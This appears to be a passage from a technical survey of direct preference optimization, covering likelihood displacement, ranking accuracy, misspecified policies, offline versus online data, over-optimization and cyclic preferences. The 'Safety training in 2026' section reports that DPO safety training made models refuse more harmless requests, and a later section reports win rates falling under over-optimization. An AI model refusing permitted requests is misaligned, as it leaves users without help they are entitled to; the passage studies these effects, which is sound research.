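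Pipano and colleagues instead change the divergence, as f-DPO does. Their argument suggests choosing a function f whose minimum is at u = 1 or above, so that lowering a dataset response's probability no longer reduces the penalty. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses f(u) = ½(log u)², which gives a response the score β(log u)/u. This score falls very steeply as a response becomes rare. At β = 0.1, if the chosen response keeps its original probability, the policy reaches a preference probability of 0.9 by making the rejected response about ten times less likely, whereas DPO needs a factor of about 3.5 billion. The score peaks when a response is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model and then declines, so raising a good response's probability further does not reduce the loss. Pipano and colleagues report that SquaredPO reduced displacement on Reddit summarization with an 8-billion-parameter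 Llama 3 model and performed about as well as DPO.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(\bar p(y_l) - 0.10)\big)$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the worked pair, $\bar p$ is 0.216 for the rejected response, so g is 0.997 and the gate has almost no effect. At a mean of 0.05, g would be 0.08.

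The table compares several losses on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. It shows changes in log-probability from the SFT model.

| Loss | Gap between chosen and rejected (ρ) | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
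| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO-Shift reduces the weight of every rejected response on the same schedule, which made little difference here. IPO, which limits how far the gap can grow, and Cal-DPO, which adds a pointwise target for each response, both prevented most of the damage. IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same gap with very different effects on unrelated text, so little can be inferred from the gap about what else has changed.

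With DPO, the log-probability of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85. Mouiche and Bahi attribute this to a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already unlikely response moves probability mainly to the most likely ones. Razin and colleagues prove that squeezing alone can't lower the chosen response's probability in the simplest case, but both mechanisms may operate in a full network. The model in this experiment was very small and trained for five or six passes over the data, far longer than usual, so the falls in probability are probably larger than in ordinary DPO runs.

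### Safety training in 2026

More recent safety experiments found the opposite failure. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) applied several preference losses to eight families of open models, using a dataset of safe and unsafe responses. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, made the models much harder to misuse. But the models also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse responses, and the preferred responses became less likely during training. IPO caused few unnecessary refusals but improved safety only slightly.

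Both outcomes fit the account based on hidden representations. When both responses are refusals, the difference between their representations can point towards compliance. When one response is safe and the other harmful, the difference points towards caution, and training can make the model cautious on harmless prompts too. Cherednichenko and Klypa did not test this explanation.

Their own loss, Suan, separates the preference from the comparison with the reference model:

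$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma(\delta_\theta + \tau) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} \log \cosh\big(\tfrac{1}{2} h_\theta(x,y)\big)$$

The first term depends on the policy's own gap. The second term is smallest when both responses have their original probabilities, so it resists a fall in either. Suan was almost as safe as DPO and avoided most of DPO's unnecessary refusals and loss of quality. In the main comparison, however, Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings but used the published defaults for the other methods. When they also varied β for DPO and SafeDPO on a Llama 3.1 model, Suan still did better on helpfulness and harmless requests.

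A larger margin doesn't indicate better safety training either. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing the prompt reduces a model's uncertainty about each response. They then split 20,000 safety pairs in half by the difference in this measure between the chosen and rejected responses. DPO produced larger margins on the half with larger differences. Yet a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 4 points higher on XSTest and 1.3 points higher on StrongReject, two safety tests, when trained on the other half. They propose giving less weight to the log-ratio of whichever response the prompt makes more predictable.

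### When the policy still favours the rejected response

Likelihood displacement doesn't usually reverse the ranking of a pair. In most of Razin and colleagues' experiments, the chosen response ended up less likely than before but still more likely than the rejected one. A wrong ranking usually comes from the reference model.

Suppose the reference model has $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -10$, so it makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one. The true reward gap is 0.5, so 62% of people prefer the chosen response. With β = 0.1, the formula for the RLHF optimum in the section on DPO gives $\delta^*$ = −10 + 0.5/0.1 = −5. The optimal policy still makes the rejected response about 148 times as likely, because such a weak preference doesn't justify the KL penalty for reversing the order. For the optimal policy to make the chosen response more likely, the reward gap would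 have to exceed 1 (more than 73% of people preferring the chosen response), or β would have to be below 0.05.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, call the share of pairs with a positive δ the policy's ranking accuracy. The implicit reward's accuracy is the share with a positive ρ, so the two accuracies can differ widely. The policy ranks a pair correctly only when the pair's DPO loss falls to $-\log \sigma(-\beta\delta_{\text{ref}})$ or below. The loss starts at 0.69 and, at β = 0.1, has to fall to 0.60 if $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −2, to 0.31 if it is −10, and to 0.007 if it is −50.

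In practice, DPO corrects few wrong rankings. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data for five passes. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the reduction in loss came from widening gaps that were already in the right direction. GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave similar results.

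They also measured the accuracy of published models on pairs with several human votes each, and used the votes to estimate how accurate a perfectly optimized policy would be. The table shows the median estimate over a range of β.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Perfect optimization | Accuracy per token | Perfect optimization, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
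| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The estimates for perfect optimization are probably too high. When only a few people vote on a pair, they often agree by chance, and the formula then treats the preference as almost certain.

Response length may explain much of why accuracy is below 50%. People often choose the longer response, and each extra token lowers its log-probability. Seven extra tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5 lower δ by about 10. Dividing each response's log-probability by its length raises accuracy to just above chance.

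Ranking accuracy is also an incomplete measure of quality. Any particular long response is extremely unlikely to be sampled, so which of two such responses the model ranks higher may have little effect on what users see. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a quality measure. In their experiments, it rose with win rate early in training, but once the policy had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

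### Does a poor reference model break the equivalence with RLHF?

Yang and colleagues, whose condition for the equivalence is in the section on DPO, draw a stronger conclusion from wrongly ranked pairs. They say that if $\delta^*$ is negative for some pair, RLHF reaches a compromise between reward and KL divergence, while DPO optimizes for an advantage over the reference model and can get stuck at a policy with $\delta_{\text{ref}} < \delta_\theta < 0$.

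The substitution into the Bradley-Terry model holds whatever the sign of $\delta^*$. In the example, $\beta(\delta^* - \delta_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.5, which equals the true reward gap. An appendix to the paper acknowledges this and applies the condition to the optimum instead. It argues that the DPO loss on a pair always falls as $\delta_\theta$ rises, so DPO drives δ towards infinity while RLHF stops at −5.

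If every labeler chose the same response, the DPO loss would keep falling as the margin grew, but the Bradley-Terry reward gap would be infinite too. If 62% choose one response and 38% the other, the average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.5, where $\delta_\theta$ is −5. DPO and RLHF share this optimum, even though the policy there favours the rejected response.

The proof that the condition is necessary has the same problem. It raises δ slightly above $\delta^*$ and shows that the loss on the labelled pair falls. Moving δ from −5 to −4 lowers the loss from 0.47 to 0.44. But if $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ were +10 and $\delta^*$ were +15, the condition would hold, and moving δ from 15 to 16 would still lower the loss by the same amount. The loss falls regardless of how the reference model ranks the pair, because the proof counts only one of the two possible labels.

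Whether training gets stuck on a wrongly ranked pair depends on the gradient's weight, $\sigma(-\beta(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}}))$. At the start of training $\delta_\theta$ equals $\delta_{\text{ref}}$, so the weight is one half for every pair, although Yang and colleagues state that the gradient is small when $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is very negative. The weight then depends on how far $\delta_\theta$ has moved from $\delta_{\text{ref}}$. In the example, it would still be 0.27 when $\delta_\theta$ reached zero, the same as for a pair that started at +10 and reached +20. If $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ were −50, however, the weight would fall below 0.01 by the time $\delta_\theta$ reached zero. Training can therefore slow to a near stop before it corrects a badly ranked pair, as Chen and colleagues observed.

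The optimum shared by DPO and RLHF can still contradict the labels, and a falling loss won't reveal it. Pairs where this happens seem to be common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues estimate that $\delta^*$ is negative for 45.5% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback. $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20. That average implies a reward gap of 0.02, which would mean that only 50.5% of people prefer the typical chosen response. The rewards were probably on the wrong scale for this calculation. But even if every reward gap were 2, which corresponds to 88% agreement, and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ followed a normal distribution, $\delta^*$ would still be negative for about 30% of pairs.

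### Constrained preference optimization

Yang and colleagues' remedy adds a reward for ranking the labelled pairs correctly. They call it constrained preference optimization, or CPO, an abbreviation it shares with the unrelated loss in the section on SimPO and ORPO. It adds γ times the average $\delta_\pi$ to the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation, with one approximation, gives a loss with a target margin:

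$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\rho - m), \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The optimal gap rises by m/β. In the example, any m above 0.5 would make it positive.

The formula can't work for whole responses if taken literally. In the worked pair, the reference probabilities are $e^{-42}$ and $e^{-40}$, so with the paper's γ of 0.25, m is about 5 × 10¹⁷. No policy could reach that target, so the weight on every pair would stay at 1. The loss would then push the probabilities of rejected responses down without limit, like the "unlikelihood" baseline that produced gibberish in the original DPO experiments. If the formula used the average probability per token instead, m would be about 3, a reasonable target, so the experiments presumably used some such normalization.

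On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the constrained loss had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On ArenaHard it scored 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO, although its 90% confidence interval overlapped with SimPO's.

The advantage was much larger with a deliberately bad reference model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran preference training on the remaining pairs. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

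| Data used to spoil the reference | Pairs with negative δ* | DPO | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

This is good evidence that DPO depends on its reference model and that a target margin can help, but weaker evidence that correcting the rankings caused the improvement. In another test, with the normal reference model, Yang and colleagues replaced every negative $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero and used the ordinary DPO loss. This removes the negative starting gaps, but it scored only 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for the constrained loss. The target margin must therefore help in some other way, perhaps as it does in SimPO. A DPO baseline with the same fixed margin for every pair would have helped separate the two effects.

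The paper also proposes a stricter version, E-CPOC, which requires δ to exceed a minimum γ in every pair and has stronger guarantees. Its loss is DPO with $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ replaced by a smoothed maximum of $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ and γ. When γ is close to zero, this loss is nearly the same as the baseline that scored 23.9%. Yang and colleagues report no experiments with E-CPOC.

Requiring a positive δ in every pair also means fitting the mistaken labels. Because δ compares total log-probabilities, the requirement brings back the length bias described in the section on SimPO and ORPO.

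## DPO against a separate reward model: restricted models and fixed data

Theorem 1 implies that DPO loses nothing by using the policy as its own reward, provided that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. A real network can represent only some distributions, and a preference dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. A separate reward model can work better under both limits, but doesn't always. Neither method can handle preferences that don't fit a single score per response.

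### When the policy cannot represent the reward

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes what happens when no available policy has an implicit reward that matches the true one. The model is then misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the process that produced the data. In this case, DPO finds the implicit reward that best predicts the labelers' choices, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Pairs that occur more often count for more, so the result depends on which responses the developer happened to compare.

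Their example has three responses, here called P, Q and R, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ:

$$\pi_\theta(P) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{S}, \qquad \pi_\theta(Q) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{S}, \qquad \pi_\theta(R) = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S = e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1$$

The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each response a probability of one third. Raising θ makes P more likely and Q less likely, so no policy of this form can make both more likely than R. P's implicit reward is higher than R's by βθ and higher than Q's by 2βθ. The true differences are 1 and −1, and no value of θ gives both.

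If nearly all the comparisons are between P and R, DPO raises θ until βθ is about 1. This fits those comparisons, but it makes Q, the best response, less likely. The table shows the results at β = 1.

| Training | θ | P | Q | R | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost only P against R | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
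| DPO, equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, almost only P against Q | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

When most pairs are P–R, DPO leaves the policy worse than the reference model. More data of the same kind or a better optimizer would not help, because the labels already follow the true rewards, their number is unlimited and training finds the exact minimum. If P–Q and Q–R pairs are equally common, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction once P–R pairs make up more than about 65% of the data.

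A reward model with a separate number for each response doesn't have this problem. If there are enough comparisons to link all three responses, it recovers the true reward differences whatever the mix of pairs, and reinforcement learning then finds the best available θ. A dataset with only P–R pairs isn't enough, because it has no information about Q.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty pushes these numbers towards corrections that would not change the policy RLHF finds. In the example, adding the same amount to P and Q is such a correction when β is large, and so is adding any amount to R. Adding corrections of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 to implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 for P, Q and R gives exactly 2, 3 and 1. The policy then has θ = −0.5/β, which is also RLHF's optimum for large β.

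In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO, 32.6% after DPOP and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The comparison didn't include RLHF, so it doesn't show how much AuxDPO narrows the gap between DPO and RLHF. The theory is also hard to apply to a network with far more weights than training pairs. For such a network, the penalty is usually zero only when every correction is zero, so AuxDPO's effect depends on how strictly the developer enforces the penalty.

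### When each method wins

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods according to what each model can represent. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Policy can represent the optimum | Policy cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | RLHF is at least as good |
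| Reward model cannot | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

If neither the reward model nor the policy is good enough, but both can represent the same set of rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well. Online DPO, which trains on new responses from the current policy, can outperform both in this case. When the reward model is accurate but the policy is restricted, online DPO can't always make up for the restriction, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its loss close to the RLHF objective.

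Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large, with an existing safety classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, but lost to it when only the reward model was weak. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

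In practice, they expect the policy to be more restricted than the reward model. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy has to choose each token according to V, the average from the section on token scores. V also depends on the reference model. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy.

This complexity can also increase the amount of data DPO needs. Shi and colleagues built a two-token task where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, the error of the best reward estimator shrinks like k log d/n, while DPO's shrinks like d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, these are 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. But the better rate requires an estimator that searches for the few relevant features, which ordinary reward-model training does not do. The guaranteed error bound for a more practical estimator shrinks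 only like 1/√n, which is no better than DPO's rate where the lower limit on DPO's error applies.

The theory doesn't explain every result. In 2023, DPO beat PPO on film reviews, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a weak reward model. But DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the true reward directly, so PPO's optimization must have been part of the problem.

### Why a reward may be easier to learn

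RLHF learns from the same preference pairs as DPO, so it has no more information about human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and the best policy is available.

Their experiments on Reddit summarization nevertheless favoured using a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with DPO, then trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and used the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new pair. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than ordinary DPO's across a range of dataset sizes. Both used the same loss and settings, so the advantage didn't come from PPO.

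Swamy and colleagues suggest that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. Similarly, checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing the right direction at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from less data, a reward model can learn the check first. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies.

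Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely improved it, so extra samples alone don't seem to make optimization easier. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which fits the idea that checking summaries is simple.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when checking is as hard as writing. When the task was to write two-word summaries, online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by about 1 point at most. It gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. To check that overlap, a model needs the human summary, which it could then output as its own answer.

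Razin and colleagues' experiment on routes through networks, described in the section on reward models, shows that an implicit reward can be accurate even if the policy can't generate good answers, so difficulty in generating can't be the whole reason implicit rewards are less accurate. Their explanation, sensitivity to individual tokens, doesn't obviously predict that the gap would disappear for two-word summaries. Each explanation may account for part of DPO's disadvantage.

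### What fixed data leave unconstrained

The KL penalty in RLHF is an average over the policy's own responses. If the policy starts to produce responses that the reference model rarely would, they appear in the next batch and incur the penalty. DPO computes its loss only on the responses in the dataset.

Tang and colleagues made the difference explicit. When the policy is close to the reference model, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

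$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2$$

The term in ρ favours the chosen response, and the term in ρ² keeps the policy near the reference model. The gradient of the KL divergence has the same form as the gradient of this squared term, up to a constant, but it averages over pairs sampled from the current policy instead of the dataset.

In their summarization experiments, the squared term and the KL divergence rose together when β was large. As the squared term grew from about 0.03 to 3, the KL divergence grew from about 0.3 to 30, so small changes on the dataset accompanied much larger changes in the policy's own responses. At low β, the two no longer rose together.

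In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example of how DPO can go wrong. There are three possible responses, and the dataset compares the same two twice, with opposite labels. With a uniform reference model, the DPO loss is lowest whenever those two responses are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them a probability of 0.5 therefore has the same loss as one that gives almost all its probability to the third response, which nobody has rated, and splits the rest equally between the other two. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, and DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

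Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe the problem in terms of coverage, the largest ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability in the data. They prove that DPO is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only if this ratio is bounded for every possible policy. Online reinforcement learning needs the bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model.

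DPO's requirement is extremely demanding. A policy could put all its probability on a 200-token response to which the reference model gives a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and the bound would then have to be at least 10⁶⁰. Even good coverage isn't enough if the policy is restricted. DPO fails in the example with P, Q and R even though no policy there can more than triple a response's probability.

Moving away from the dataset is not always harmful. Song and colleagues point out that if the data contain only mediocre responses, a network that generalizes well should move probability to better ones outside the data. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on newly sampled responses, which need no labels. It beat DPO on summarization and stayed closer to the reference model. But according to Swamy and colleagues, adding such a penalty doesn't fully close the gap between DPO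 and online methods, so weak regularization explains only part of it.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimizing too strongly against an explicit reward model lowers a policy's true reward. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but optimizing too strongly with it also lowers the policy's true reward.

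Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summarization, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell with all three losses. With weak regularization, most models did best after a quarter of a pass over the data and got worse from then on.

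IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO and SLiC, and generally kept the KL divergence lower at the same β. The smallest model declined the most, while the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO.

A formula from the 2022 work on explicit reward models described the results well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and two fitted constants a and b, the win rate follows

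$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the data are stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for this exact formula.

Longer summaries were one symptom of over-optimization. Length explained more of the variation in the implicit reward in smaller models and under tighter KL limits, which suggests that models with limited capacity rely on simple features. But correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate.

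### Online DPO and reinforcement learning

The usual remedy is to keep producing new pairs. In iterative DPO, a developer trains on a whole dataset, generates responses with the new policy, labels them and trains again. Online DPO generates and labels new responses at every training step. The loss stays the same, but an explicit reward model or an answer checker usually has to label the new pairs. This brings back the separate reward and the sampling loop that DPO had removed, though not PPO's value model.

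Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much the age of the responses matters by varying how often the model that generates them receives the latest weights. In offline DPO, that model keeps its original weights throughout. They also tested the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

All runs started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with separate training for mathematics and chat. A program checked the mathematical answers, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the chat responses. GPT-4 judged the responses on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, and GPT-4o judged those on ArenaHard.

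| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
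| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Training on newer responses raised the AlpacaEval score by at least 25 points over offline DPO. In mathematics, responses up to 100 steps old worked as well as new ones, so developers can generate them in large parallel batches. Online DPO and GRPO were close in mathematics, and each scored higher on one of the chat tests. Most of offline DPO's disadvantage here therefore came from its fixed data rather than its loss.

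Earlier comparisons changed the data and the algorithm together. Shi and colleagues cite two from 2024. Xu et al. found RLHF stronger than DPO when the reward signal was perfect, and Ivison et al. found that PPO could beat DPO with a good reward model. DPO did slightly better in the Tülu 3 comparison, which used an untuned reward model.

In small models, the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning may hardly matter. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives average scores over eight kinds of task. On a 3-billion-parameter SmolLM model, PPO scored 4.94, DPO 4.70 and GRPO 4.69, compared with 4.84 before training. On a Llama 3.2 model of the same size, DPO scored 6.45, GRPO 6.36 and PPO 6.23, compared with 6.33 before training. ORPO fell to 2.12 on the Llama model, so a failed run can lower the score far more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement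 learning does.

### Preferences that do not fit one score

A better reward model or newer responses can't help when no single score per response fits the preferences. Suppose a third of a population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

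If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward, and DPO leaves the reference model unchanged. If A and B are compared four times as often as each of the other pairs, the best-fitting rewards are 0.23 for A, 0 for C and −0.23 for B. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference model, the optimal policy then produces A about 90% of the time, although two thirds of people prefer C to A. RLHF with an unrestricted reward model has the same optimal policy.

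Tang and colleagues note that maximizing a reward assumes that all responses can be put in one order. The alternative is a pairwise preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer. It can learn each of the three majorities in the cycle separately, so their frequency in the data doesn't distort them.

Such a model gives no score to maximize, so the goal has to change as well. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies and looks for one whose responses people prefer at least half the time against any opponent. In the cycle, a policy that always writes A loses to C two thirds of the time, while a policy that writes each response a third of the time wins half the time against any opponent.

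Groups can also disagree without their preferences forming a cycle. Suppose 60% of people always prefer A to B and 40% always prefer B. The Bradley-Terry reward difference is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With a uniform reference model, the optimal policy produces B 40% of the time at β = 1, but less than 2% of the time at β = 0.1. A low β therefore nearly eliminates the response that a large minority prefers.

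If each pair has one anonymous label, the same data could come from a population in which every person chooses A 60% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin et al. that identifying hidden types of labeler requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise comparisons. Some variants of DPO model the labelers as a mixture of types, but a developer who trains a single policy still has to decide how much weight to give each group.
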